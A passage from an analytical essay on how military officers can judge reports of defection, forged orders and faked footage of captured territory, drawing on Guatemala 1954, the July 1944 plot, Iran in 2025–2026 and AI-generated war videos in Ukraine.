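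The army did abandon Arbenz. On 23 June a Communist official visited Zacapa, where trainloads of soldiers had gathered to crush the invasion, and found the officers frightened and unwilling to fight. Two days later the officers sent Arbenz a message that the army would march on the capital if he didn't resign. The garrison at Chiquimula surrendered without a fight, and on 27 June Arbenz stepped down.

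The officers at Zacapa had little respect for Castillo Armas and mainly feared that the United States would send the marines if they beat him. They had good reason to fear this, because since late May the US Navy had been stopping ships bound for Guatemala, including French and British ones, in open violation of international law. CIA officers afterwards credited the radio and the air attacks with breaking Árbenz's nerve, but false reports that the government was losing don't easily explain why army officers deserted it while it was winning on the battlefield.

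An account by the historian Douglas Kraft, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2004), includes both causes: fictitious broadcasts about an advancing rebel force, meant to unnerve the army, and senior officers' growing fear of an American invasion if the rebels failed. Events fit the second better. On 20 June the CIA's staff in Guatemala City reported that the government was recovering its nerve, and more intense broadcasting later in the week had no effect that they could see. An officer they had asked to lead a coup kept waiting for a bigger show of force, even after rebel planes bombed a fortress in the capital. The CIA did not later ask the captured Guatemalan officers why they had turned, so the most direct evidence is missing.

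Recruits brought Castillo Armas's force to about 1,200 in and around the towns where it met no resistance. Near Zacapa, where regular troops were close by, the number of rebels fell from 180 to 30 in six days. The station broadcast the same victories to both areas, so people seem to have responded to what was happening near them.

The broadcasts may have had more influence on civilians. When Arbenz tried to arm his supporters on 26 June, only a handful came. But there were no weapons for them, and they would have had to fight the army as well as the rebels.

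### The campaign to split Iran's forces

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump promised "total immunity" to members of the armed forces, the police and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps who laid down their weapons, and "certain death" to those who didn't. The Guards are a military force, separate from the regular army, charged with protecting the Islamic Republic.

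At 9:52 that morning, soon after the first explosions, phones across Iran began to show notifications from a prayer-time app called BadeSaba. The first said that help had arrived. *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) reports that others over the next half hour urged soldiers to lay down their weapons and promised an amnesty. Hackread's *Popular Iranian App BadeSaba was Hacked* quotes one that invited them to "join the liberation army". Fortune (2026) reports that the app sent surrender instructions to rank-and-file Guards the next day. According to Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defence official later said that Israel had hacked the app but denied that Israel had run PRISONBREAK.

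Schneier, in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, cites more than 5 million downloads of the app from Google's store, while Olejnik gives 37 million installations. Neither figure measures how many soldiers read the messages.

The notifications were appeals and threats. They could change what an officer expected to gain or lose by defecting, but they contained no reports of colleagues defecting. They may still have affected what he expected others to do, because he knew that the men around him had probably seen them too.

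Hackers also took down or altered several Iranian news sites, including the state agency IRNA's. Some of the sites displayed a claim that the Guards and the Basij had suffered "a crippling blow". Olejnik says the replacement text on several sites has been confirmed, but warns that some reports of the hacking may be propaganda. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reports that the attackers also used Iranian television stations.

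Israeli agents telephoned individual commanders. JNS's *Mossad is calling senior Iranian commanders and pressuring them to stand aside* describes a recording of one of supposedly hundreds of these calls. The caller tells a senior police officer that he is on a blacklist, recites the names of his wife, daughter and parents, and warns that the officer will share Khamenei's fate unless he sides with the people. The officer swears that he isn't an enemy and begs for help. i24NEWS's *'We know everything about you'* reports that the callers asked officials to stand aside if unrest broke out. An officer needs much weaker evidence to stand aside than to change sides.

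Israel had tried this on a smaller scale in June 2025, when it warned about 20 officials by phone, in letters left on doorsteps or through their spouses, according to Ynet's *Israeli agents conducted warning talks with Iranian officials to undermine the regime*.

Anyone with stolen records could recite the names of an officer's family, but the threat was frightening because Israel really was killing senior officials. A recording of the call is much weaker evidence for everyone else than the call was for the officer. JNS got its recording from Israeli intelligence sources. An Israeli also supplied the recording of a 2025 call, with the agent's voice masked, and the newspaper then removed the general's voice to protect him, The Spokesman-Review reports. Software can now fake a commander's side of such a call. Even a fake could endanger the officer, because his superiors might stop trusting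 him. If he fled for that reason, the report would have caused the defection it described without persuading any of his colleagues.

### Claims of mass defection

In March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Iranian forces, "We're starting to see defections", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said desertions were widespread. Trump said there had been many military defections. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, had announced in January that more than 100,000 people from the security forces and ministries had signed up as potential defectors.

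Pahlavi's supporters signed up through a QR code that he had advertised since the 2025 war. The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* says that, to its author's knowledge, no one, including American officials, had offered to vet them. Signing up takes a minute, and an Iranian intelligence officer, a teenager or a program could do it. Even a real colonel could sign up without revealing anything in public and carry on working as before. The number of sign-ups is therefore weak evidence of how many people would defect.

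Other claims had equally weak support. In 2025 an X account claiming to belong to the Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, wrote that hundreds of Guards had contacted it. The Jerusalem Post notes that Israeli officials hadn't commented on who owned the account. During the 2026 war, Weiss (2026) reported in *'Nothing to Save'* that a Basij commander had thrown his phone into the rubble of a bombed building so that his superiors would think he was dead. The commander had told a taxi driver, and the story reached Weiss through Maneli Mirkhan, who runs an organisation planning for a democratic Iran. Mirkhan also said the regime was still in place.

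The Washington Institute found reports of only five high-level defections. Two diplomats, one in Austria and one at the UN in Geneva, left in January, after the massacre of protesters and before the war began. An interior ministry official and two more diplomats left during the war. In March, Asadzade (2026) wrote in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* that there had been no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership.

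Some soldiers and militiamen did desert. According to the Washington Institute, men left barracks, missile units and Basij units in Tehran, some because their commanders had neglected them. Late pay disrupted deployments, and some men reportedly went home to be with their families. The institute judged that these desertions had not changed the course of the war. The internet shutdown made the numbers impossible to check.

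Empty barracks were poor evidence of desertion. In Liberties' *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), a riot police officer describes colleagues moving from their bases into hospitals and shopping centres to avoid the bombing. His phone number had changed six times, and a new superior arrived each week and then disappeared. Anyone who rang his old number or looked into his barracks might have concluded that he had deserted, but he was still in the force, though afraid and angry.

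Israel was also much less hopeful in private than in its public appeals. In mid-March a leaked American cable described Israeli officials as believing that Iran's government was "not cracking" and that protesters would "get slaughtered", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they’ll be ‘slaughtered’* (2026). An official judging the public claims would have learned a lot from that cable, since Israel had every reason to tell its ally if the Guards were defecting.

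Iran's leaders were still in power in June, according to Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026). Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) reports that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, replaced several top security chiefs in August, although he hadn't appeared in public since taking office. Sleiman's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the new military leaders as hardliners. An officer who had treated the leader's months of absence as proof of collapse would have made a serious mistake.

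### Why did the Guards hold together?

Asadzade emphasises that power in Iran is spread across the Guards, the Basij, the clergy, the courts and other organisations. The Washington Institute reports that, after the 2025 war, the state had four layers of serving and retired officers ready to replace those who were killed. Having replacements ready would also protect the state against defections, because if a deputy takes over within hours, other commanders have less reason to think that one man's departure has brought the regime closer to collapse.

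The institute also points out that many senior clerics have nowhere to go, and that the United States had offered neither safe passage to a particular country nor public rewards for defecting. Someone who can't leave and expects to be tried or killed if the government falls may have no threshold at all, and may keep fighting however many others defect.

The bombing may also have made people rally to the state. Asadzade describes critics of the government, including women who had joined earlier protests, attending rallies to support it. *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger* (Izadi 2026) draws on a survey of 2,667 Iranian adults that was under way when Iran and Israel first clashed openly in April 2024. Support for giving the Guards a larger political role was about 35 percentage points higher after Iran's missile attack than before it. But the survey covered the general public, and an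 officer's loyalty may depend on other things.

Disbelief is another possible explanation. The appeals came from countries that were bombing the people they addressed, and the scholar Narges Bajoghli told The Washington Post that Iranians had long been sceptical of Israel's intentions. None of these accounts includes officers saying whether they believed the messages, so it is hard to tell how much disbelief mattered.

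Wartime nationalism can't easily explain why the Washington Institute lists only two high-level defectors from the January protests, when the security forces were killing their fellow citizens and no foreign country was bombing them. Strong institutions and the lack of exits could explain both January and March. At least four of the five known defectors were diplomats, which also suggests that an exit matters. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because public defections to the West are the easiest to count, and the list wouldn't include an officer in Isfahan who quietly ignored orders.

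Granovetter's warning against inferring what individuals want from what a group does applies to Iran's commanders. They may have been firmly loyal, or several may have been waiting for someone else to defect first. The campaign also relied mainly on appeals, threats and unsupported totals, so it doesn't show how the Guards would have reacted to a convincing fabrication of a commander they knew defecting with his troops.

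### Invented deserters in Ukraine

Forgers have made many fake videos of defection, although usually of people nobody knows. From November 2025, as Russian troops besieged the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI-generated clips and images showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping, laying down their weapons or saying that officials had forced them into the army. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP, examined more than 70 accounts that shared them in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Some clips drew millions of views.

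Many of the clips seem to have come from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and a few still carried its logo. Some had obvious mistakes, such as a headless soldier jumping in the background or a man walking easily with his leg in a cast. One weeping "Ukrainian" had the face of Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber living in exile, who complained that many viewers believed the clip.

AFP couldn't establish who made most of the clips. An analyst at NewsGuard thought a coordinated campaign was possible because the clips were so alike, but she noted that people can earn money from popular TikTok videos. The subtitles and the choice of platforms suggest many were meant for viewers abroad. If so, they were probably made to persuade Ukraine's supporters that its army was finished. Similar clips of Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment circulated on pro-Ukrainian channels.

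The investigation doesn't identify any Ukrainian soldier who deserted because of these videos. A battalion commander would have little reason to count a weeping stranger from an unnamed unit as a defector, though he might expect more defections if the videos persuaded foreign governments to send less ammunition. Ukraine has had a serious problem with real desertion, which makes the fakes easier to believe and means that debunking them doesn't show that morale is good.

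### Which reports of defection deserve most weight?

A report of defection, like an announcement, is stronger evidence when a known person appears before witnesses. It is strongest when he appears somewhere from which he can't easily return to his old job.

| Report | What a forger would need | What it shows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "Thousands are defecting" | A statement | Very little about any particular unit |
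| 100,000 online sign-ups | Software, or people with time to spare | Some people are interested, at no cost to themselves |
| A weeping soldier whom nobody can identify | A video generator | One soldier has had enough |
| A recorded call with a named commander | A voice clone and some personal details | He said these things, perhaps only to end a threat |
| A named official meeting reporters abroad | The official himself | He has given up his post and probably can't go home |
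| A named commander appearing openly with the challenger in his own garrison town | The commander, and troops who don't arrest him | He has changed sides, and his men have at least tolerated it |

The five Iranian officials were much better evidence than Pahlavi's 100,000 sign-ups, because each was named and had a post to lose. But the defection of a diplomat in Vienna is good evidence of his opinion of the government and much weaker evidence of what a Guards brigade will do, because he commands no troops. General Ali Mohsen's defection in Yemen in 2011 mattered far more because his division went with him.

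A series of true reports can also mislead. Suppose a country has 2,000 senior officials and 1% of them resign, flee or disappear in an ordinary month. A campaign could publicise one of these 20 departures every weekday for four weeks. Each report would pass a fact-check, but together they would look like a cascade. An officer needs to know whether more people are leaving than usual, and whether any of them hold jobs like his own.

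He can also check whether the supposed defector is still at work. If the man chairs the morning briefing in front of people the officer trusts, the report is false, or at least premature. An absence is harder to interpret. The Iranian riot police had left their bases to avoid bombs, and General Akar was missing from his post in Turkey because the plotters had taken him hostage. The officer should count a missing colleague as a defector only when someone he trusts has seen the man with the other side and free to leave.

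## Can a forged order move troops?

An officer who hears that a colleague has defected can think about it for an hour before doing anything. He has less time if he is ordered to act immediately, because his superiors may punish him for delaying. He may have to obey or refuse before he has worked out who is winning.

An officer who receives an order needs to know whether it came from the person it names, and whether that person still has the authority to give it. Authentication can only confirm who sent the order. In peacetime that is usually enough, because everyone agrees who commands whom. In a regime crisis, a general may send a genuine order an hour after the president has dismissed him.

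### Berlin, 20 July 1944

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under Hitler's conference table in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin, believing Hitler was dead. Hitler was only slightly hurt. Stauffenberg was chief of staff of the Reserve Army, which had troops inside Germany, and he and General Friedrich Olbricht meant to use it to overthrow the government. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes how they adapted "Valkyrie", an official plan for mobilising the Reserve Army quickly. The commanders of Germany's 17 military districts already had the plan, and every Friday they reported how many troops they had ready for it.

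The plotters began their main teleprinter message by announcing that Hitler was dead. They then accused party leaders of trying to seize power and declared a state of emergency under the army. An officer who obeyed would think he was putting down a coup, so the plotters didn't have to persuade him to defect. This is a great advantage of a false order over a false report.

These messages went out through genuine army channels. One, sent at 6 p.m., told district commanders to arrest ministers, regional party leaders and senior police chiefs. The text in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (1960) carries the name of General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army. But *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (Heinemann, 2020) reports that Fromm had telephoned Hitler's headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to take part, so the plotters had locked him up. A district commander who checked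 whether the message came from Fromm's headquarters would have found that it did.

Most district commanders waited because, Heinemann explains, their staffs needed time to decode the messages, and the announcement of Hitler's death arrived with radio reports that he had survived. In Berlin, the officer in charge of the plotters' own signals centre began to hold back their orders. In Paris, however, the army arrested the SS and security officials as planned.

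The plotters also lost hours on 20 July because they couldn't risk sending the first alert before the attack on Hitler again. They had done so on 15 July, but the attack never took place and they had to pretend the alert was an exercise. Fromm reprimanded Olbricht for it.

The most important unit in Berlin was a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer. Soon after 4 p.m., according to the report Remer wrote two days later, the city commandant, General Paul von Hase, summoned him. Hase told him that Hitler had had an accident and that the army had taken over executive power, and ordered him to seal off the government quarter (*Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte, 1954). Remer knew Hase and was standing in his office, so he had no reason to doubt who was giving the order. By 6:30 three of his companies had closed off the quarter.

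Remer wrote that he was uneasy from the start because he saw no written orders and nobody mentioned a successor to Hitler. One of his companions, Lieutenant Hans Hagen, worked for the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, and went to see him. According to Hagen's account in Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte (1955), Goebbels knew about the bomb but not the coup, and he called the news impossible until Hagen pointed out that a company of the battalion was driving past outside.

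Hase then forbade Remer to visit Goebbels, but Remer went anyway. Goebbels told Remer he had spoken to Hitler minutes earlier, then arranged a telephone call between the two men. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice, and Remer said he did. Hitler put Remer under his direct command and told him to crush the revolt. Heinemann puts the call at about 7 p.m. Remer's men later occupied the plotters' headquarters.

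Remer had good reason to exaggerate his early doubts, because he had spent the afternoon sealing off ministers for the plotters. Heinemann credits Hagen with becoming suspicious early, and writes that Remer was still unsure until he spoke to Hitler.

Late that evening, officers loyal to Hitler freed Fromm. He announced that a court martial had condemned Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others, and men from Remer's battalion shot them in the courtyard. By then Hitler had given Fromm's command to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and sent word that nobody was to obey Fromm's orders.

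| Order | Did the named man give it? | Did he have the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Hase tells Remer to seal off the government quarter | Yes | No, because it relied on a false claim that the army had taken over |
| A telex in Fromm's name tells commanders to arrest ministers | No | No, for the same reason |
| Hitler tells Remer to crush the revolt | Yes | Yes |
| Fromm orders soldiers to shoot the four plotters | Yes | No, because Hitler had replaced him |

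Perfect authentication would have exposed only the telex. Hase and Fromm really did give the other two invalid orders, in person.

### Why Hitler's voice would no longer be enough

Goebbels would have needed a gifted mimic to fake that call in 1944, and the mimic would have had to answer questions as Hitler would. Remer had also met Hitler, who had presented him with a decoration. Software can now imitate a voice in live conversation, and heads of state leave many recordings to copy. In the experiments described earlier, voice clones usually passed for the people they copied, although the listeners didn't know the speakers.

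Hitler himself also suggested his voice as proof. A forger would do the same, since callers naturally offer a test they expect to pass.

Remer also had to trust Goebbels, who arranged the call. He could see that Goebbels was free and at work, but if Hitler had died, Goebbels would have had a strong reason to pretend he was alive. Today, someone in Goebbels's position could also fake Hitler's voice. Fromm's check was somewhat better because he placed his own call to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at Hitler's headquarters. But he too heard only a voice, and a forger who controlled the line could now imitate Keitel.

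Another of Remer's checks that evening would work just as well now. An armoured unit had stopped nearby, and a colonel had told its commander that the tanks were under General Heinz Guderian's orders alone. Remer didn't know which side Guderian was on. Lieutenant Colonel Gehrke, who had commanded the guard battalion before him, went to where the tanks were gathering, then came back and reported that the unit supported Hitler.

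### False orders from outside the chain of command

Stauffenberg could use the army's teleprinters because he worked at its headquarters. Outsiders usually have to send false orders through channels open to anyone, which gives recipients an immediate reason to doubt the orders.

On 21 September 2017, less than three weeks after North Korea's largest nuclear test, some American soldiers in South Korea and their families received fake text and Facebook messages telling families and non-essential civilian staff to leave the peninsula. The text message was presented as an "official alert", according to Army Times (2017). Task & Purpose's *Who's The Jerk Who Hit US Troops In South Korea* reports that a handful of recipients told their chain of command. A military spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2017) that someone had reported the hoax within an hour of the first messages. The American command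 denied the order on Facebook and reminded families to confirm any evacuation message with their relative in the military and their unit's evacuation representative.

ClearanceJobs (2017) concluded that the messages had fooled nobody, because the evacuation procedure includes a second check. That may be right, but Reuters' *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders sent to U.S. military* reported that the command didn't yet know how many people had received the messages or who was responsible. The families had also practised evacuating, so they knew whom to ask, whereas a colonel ordered to arrest his president has probably never rehearsed what to do.

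In March 2022, a fake video of President Zelensky called on an army at war to surrender. Hackers put it on the website of Ukraine 24, a Ukrainian television channel, and ran a similar message in text across the channel's live broadcast. The video, which also spread on social media, showed a synthetic Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. His head didn't match his body, and his voice was too deep. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky responded the same day with a video of his own. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

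Better software would fix the flaws in the head and the voice, but the order would still have come through an unusual channel. A brigade commander would expect to hear about a surrender from his own headquarters, and could check with them. A Brookings report on deepfakes in armed conflict lists false orders from military leaders as a possible use, but says such tactics "can and often will fail".

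In June 2025, someone impersonated the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in private messages, using an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes a department cable saying that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the voice was AI-generated and that the aim was probably to obtain information or access to accounts. The impostor isn't known to have ordered anyone to do anything, but the same method could be used to send an order.

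It is unclear whether anyone fell for it. eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* reports that some recipients believed the messages at first, but according to Fortune (2025), the cable didn't identify them. The department discovered the impersonation and warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, more than two weeks after the first contact, and a coup could be over long before then. A minister could have protected himself sooner by calling the department, since he couldn't question a voicemail and anyone can choose a display name.

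### Did a false call gather Iran's commanders?

The most serious claim about a forged summons concerns General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' missile and air force. Israel killed him and his deputies when it attacked Iran on the night of 12–13 June 2025. The opposition outlet Iran International reported that the Mossad had arranged their meeting with a convincing fake phone call and that a single missile then killed them all. Ynetnews' *Israel used DNA, fake phone calls* summarised the report a month after the war.

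The story began earlier, in Israel, when the commentator Amit Segal said on a podcast on 16 June that a fake call had brought 20 senior officers to a bunker. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reported that Israeli sources had confirmed this. ProPublica later described a fake message summoning Iran's top military leaders to a "phantom meeting", and also put the dead at 20. Its article drew on interviews with ten unnamed current and former Israeli intelligence officials.

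These accounts differ on important details. Segal described a call, while ProPublica described a message. The Jewish Chronicle's sources said the deception began days before the strike, but ProPublica dated the message to early in the attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that the officers were meeting to discuss how to retaliate. That purpose could have been the pretext for a false summons or the reason for a real meeting.

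There is strong evidence that a strike killed a group of commanders, but much weaker evidence that a forgery had brought them together. Israeli officials had an interest in making Iran's officers distrust their own communications, and Iran International may have just repeated what Israelis had already said. Israel could also find real meetings, as it did four days into the war by hacking bodyguards' phones, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel targeted Iranian leaders in June by hacking bodyguards' phones*. The people who could best describe the summons are dead. None of these accounts establishes that AI imitated anyone's voice.

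If the story is true, the order worked partly because it was ordinary. Commanders expect urgent meetings when war seems close, and attending one doesn't feel like a momentous decision. They could obey without betraying a government or believing that a leader had died.

### How armies check who sent an order

Armies have long assumed that an enemy might try to give orders to their units, so they use a check called challenge and reply. The sender and receiver of an order hold the same secret table. The receiver picks an entry and reads it out, and the sender must give the matching reply. If each reply is two letters, a stranger has one chance in 676 of guessing it. Units replace the tables regularly, so an old one soon becomes useless.

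For the gravest orders, a commander may hold a sealed code and act only on a message that contains the matching code. Commanders can also sign orders digitally. Procedures may require the recipient to confirm an order with the sender's superior, or require a second officer to approve it before anyone carries it out.

| Check | What it shows if the order passes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
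| Challenge and reply | The caller has the current table | The caller has joined the plot, or his captors are making him answer |
| Code held in advance | Someone with access to the codes released the order | That person has lost the authority to do so |
| Digital signature | Someone used the sender's key, and the text hasn't changed since | Plotters have seized the key, or the recipient's computer displays a different text |
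| Confirmation up the chain | Another person supports the order | He is also in the plot, or a forger controls the line to him |

All these checks work better against outsiders than against insiders. AI can copy a general's voice and writing style, but that doesn't help it guess a random code it has never seen. Stauffenberg would have passed most of these checks, since he was who he said he was and sent his orders from the right building. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters likewise sent their martial-law directive through the military's own message system.

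A compromised computer can defeat good cryptography. If officers read their orders through an AI assistant, for example, an intruder could show them a false summary of a genuine signed order. An officer can guard against this by reading the original on a separate device, provided the intruder hasn't compromised that too.

Armies can cancel a dismissed officer's codes and keys, but somebody has to send the cancellation, and units have to decide whether to believe it. In a regime crisis, each side may cancel the other's codes and keys. On the evening of 20 July, the plotters sent telexes naming Fromm as commander in the home territory at 6 p.m. and General Erich Hoepner at 8:20, while Hitler had given command of the Reserve Army to Himmler. With digital signatures, a district commander could have checked which of these men had signed an order, but he would still have had to decide which man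 to obey, and that depended on whether Hitler was alive and whether the army would still follow him.

### Action or delay?

A false order is more likely to delay troops than to move them, because a little doubt is enough to make an officer wait, but he needs high confidence to do something dangerous. Suppose he is ordered to arrest a minister. If the order is valid and he waits to check it, he angers his superior, which we can count as 10 units of harm to him. If it is false and he obeys, he has joined a coup by mistake, which we can count as 90. If f is the probability that the order is false, the expected harm is 90f from obeying and 10(1 − f) from waiting, so he should wait when f is above 10%.

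A forger who wants him to arrest the minister therefore has to keep his doubt below 10%. To stop him from acting on a genuine order, a forger only has to raise his doubt above 10%, perhaps by sending a second order that contradicts it. Even if he thinks the genuine order is four times as likely to be valid as the forged one, he still sees a 20% chance that it's false, so he waits.

The result is different for a summons to a meeting. If he thinks that obeying a false summons would waste an hour, a loss of 5, and that waiting would still mean a loss of 10 if the summons were valid, he should go unless he thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be false. If someone did deceive the Iranian commanders, they may have weighed the risk of a wasted journey sensibly but overlooked the risk of being bombed.

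Most German district commanders behaved as the first calculation suggests, and Jander thinks the plotters relied too heavily on their orders being obeyed. The delay hurt them because they needed troops to arrest a government that was still working, but it would have helped plotters who already held the capital and only wanted distant garrisons to stay away.

Fear of false orders can also slow down real ones, because an officer who stops answering his phone to avoid forgeries will miss his commander's calls too. In June 2025 the Mossad publicly warned Iranians to avoid members of the Guards who were receiving calls or messages on their personal devices. The Institute for the Study of War thought the warning might make the Guards less willing to use those devices.

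The known cases may understate how often false orders succeed, because an army that obeyed one has good reason to keep quiet about it. They probably also understate how often officers deliberately delay, because a colonel who waited to see who would win can say afterwards that the order reached him late.

The exceptions in Berlin and Paris show that orders from a real superior can get troops to act. Remer's men had finished sealing off the government quarter about half an hour before he spoke to Hitler, and he then reversed the move. But soldiers also shot the four plotters on the orders of a general who no longer had any right to command them, which nobody could reverse. An officer who has time to check only one order should therefore check the one he couldn't undo.

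## Do troop movements and captured places still prove control?

An officer who no longer trusts his orders may watch what the troops do instead. Holding an airport for a day takes soldiers, fuel, food and a commander the soldiers obey, and anyone who doubts the claim can drive to the gate. A losing side can rarely keep that up. But most officials learn who holds an airport from a video or a map, and in 2026 Russian units showed how little effort it takes to fake one.

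Even an officer who sees troops himself can mistake which side they are on. In Moscow in August 1991, the junta sent tanks to the Russian parliament, and some of the crews went over to Yeltsin. An observer who counted every tank outside as the junta's would have been wrong about those. A column on the road shows that its soldiers are obeying someone, but an observer has to see whom they arrest, protect or let through to learn who that is.

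### Flags over villages that Russia hadn't captured

*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Russian fakes. It comes from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the war from public sources. The institute found at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos between 1 June and 30 August, and commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them as altered with high confidence. The videos supposedly showed Russian soldiers with flags in Ukrainian towns and villages, most of which Ukraine still held at the end of August.

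The forgers often took real footage of a village and used AI to insert a soldier with a flag. Analysts usually check such videos by geolocation, which means matching the buildings and roads to satellite images. These videos passed because the buildings were real, and several Russian bloggers supplied maps to help people find the spot. Geolocation can establish where the camera was, but not that a soldier stood there or that his side controls the place.

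Many of the fakes had visible mistakes. One soldier was far too tall and then vanished, and a flag melted into a roof. The forgers used jump cuts and sudden zooms to keep the soldiers on screen only briefly. The count of 35 probably misses the better fakes, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks the true total is higher. The count could also include some genuine videos, since the analysts relied on their own judgement for up to 25 of them.

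Russian commentators who support the war mocked the faked victories as "neural flag-sticking", according to *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* (McHardy, 2026). Their complaints are some of the best evidence of the fakery, stronger than Ukraine's denials, because these commentators wanted the victories to be real.

The software traced some of the fakes to the public video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Seedance, from ByteDance. OpenAI closed its Sora app in April and reportedly planned to end other access in September, but the fakes continued. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, describes one from mid-November supposedly showing a Russian artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka.

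### Two men and a flag

Russian units were staging captures before they used AI. *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes small groups slipping between Ukrainian positions, unfurling a flag in front of a drone, and then running away or, more often, dying soon afterwards. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the practice had begun by September 2025.

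AI has made the deception easier, and the resulting video is weaker evidence. A real flag-raising at least shows that two soldiers could reach the village, while the AI version may show only that a drone could. Sources in the Ukrainian command said that infiltration was still the main method and that Russian units turned to AI when even small groups couldn't get in, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

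An army may have real soldiers in a city without controlling it. In June 2026 a Ukrainian corps commander said that Russian officers had reported capturing Kostiantynivka and were now trying to make the claim true. He estimated that 93 to 153 Russian soldiers had got into parts of the city, UNITED24 Media reported. Genuine footage of those soldiers would have been easy to obtain but would have proved very little about who held the city.

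Reusing old footage takes even less effort. In August Ukraine announced that it had liberated 26 villages, and within days a Russian blogger responded with flag videos from nearly 30 places. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that some were probably AI-made or altered and that others were old recordings presented as new. An old recording can show real soldiers in the right village, but it doesn't prove who holds the village now.

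### How a false capture reaches the top

The forgers were often trying to deceive their own superiors. A Russian war blogger quoted in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) describes how a battalion sends a fake to its regiment, whose commander believes it and passes it on. Headquarters concludes that Russia holds the area and sends in troops, who come under fire from Ukrainians who never left. The blogger himself once shared an official report that a village had been captured, and soldiers at the front wrote to tell him it was wrong.

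A person familiar with Putin's thinking gave the Financial Times a similar account. As McHardy quotes it, the person said each officer boasts of the capture to the next one up, and "by the time they're done reporting they've already retreated". Commanders then issue orders as if Russian troops still held the village and could attack from it.

Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region, is the best-documented case. In late September the Russian defence ministry claimed to have encircled it, but analysts placed the nearest Russian forces 10.2 kilometres from its south-eastern outskirts (Stanovych, 2026, *They say Dobropillia is encircled, but they are actually 10+ km away*). On 16 October Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, announced that Russia had captured the town. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState still showed it under Ukrainian control (NV, 2026, *Putin and Gerasimov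 claim new gains in Ukraine*).

Russia's defence ministry circulated drone footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building. Partway through, the flag jumps as if its other edge were now attached to the pole. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, said that neither compression nor a camera fault could explain this, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

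Europa Liberă Moldova's *Ce se întâmplă, de fapt, la Dobropilia* reports that Russian soldiers were trying to get into Dobropillia but couldn't consolidate their positions there. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that the road north from the town was still clear at the end of November, more than six weeks after Russia claimed the town, although Russian-held ground lay only 1.4 kilometres from the road. Ukraine was in danger of losing Dobropillia but had not yet lost it.

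It is hard to tell whether Putin believed such reports. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026) cites two former senior Kremlin officials who thought he was increasingly deluded about the front. But the claims were also useful to him. His aide said Putin emphasised the capture of Kostiantynivka in a call with President Trump on 4 July, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin used the claim to influence the American government.

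A president in a regime crisis could make the same mistake. If the commander of his guard sends a video of loyal soldiers at the airport, the president may stay in the capital because he thinks he can still fly out. But the commander has a reason to send the video even if he has lost the airport, because he doesn't want to admit it.

### Do dismissals deter the forgers?

On 27 July a Russian blogger posted a video of an improbably tall soldier raising a flag near Bilyi Kolodyaz, a village in the Kharkiv region, and credited the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment. Three days later a Telegram channel claimed that the general in charge of the sector had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders. In December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had removed the commander of another regiment, in the Dobropillia area, for presenting AI-manipulated videos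 as evidence of advances. NV reported that the Institute for the Study of War treated Lee's report as unconfirmed and couldn't say whether the case was isolated.

Similar dismissals were reported before the AI videos. In November 2024, according to SOFX, Russian channels claimed that the army had arrested or removed several senior commanders for false reports that had led to assaults with heavy losses near the village of Bilohorivka.

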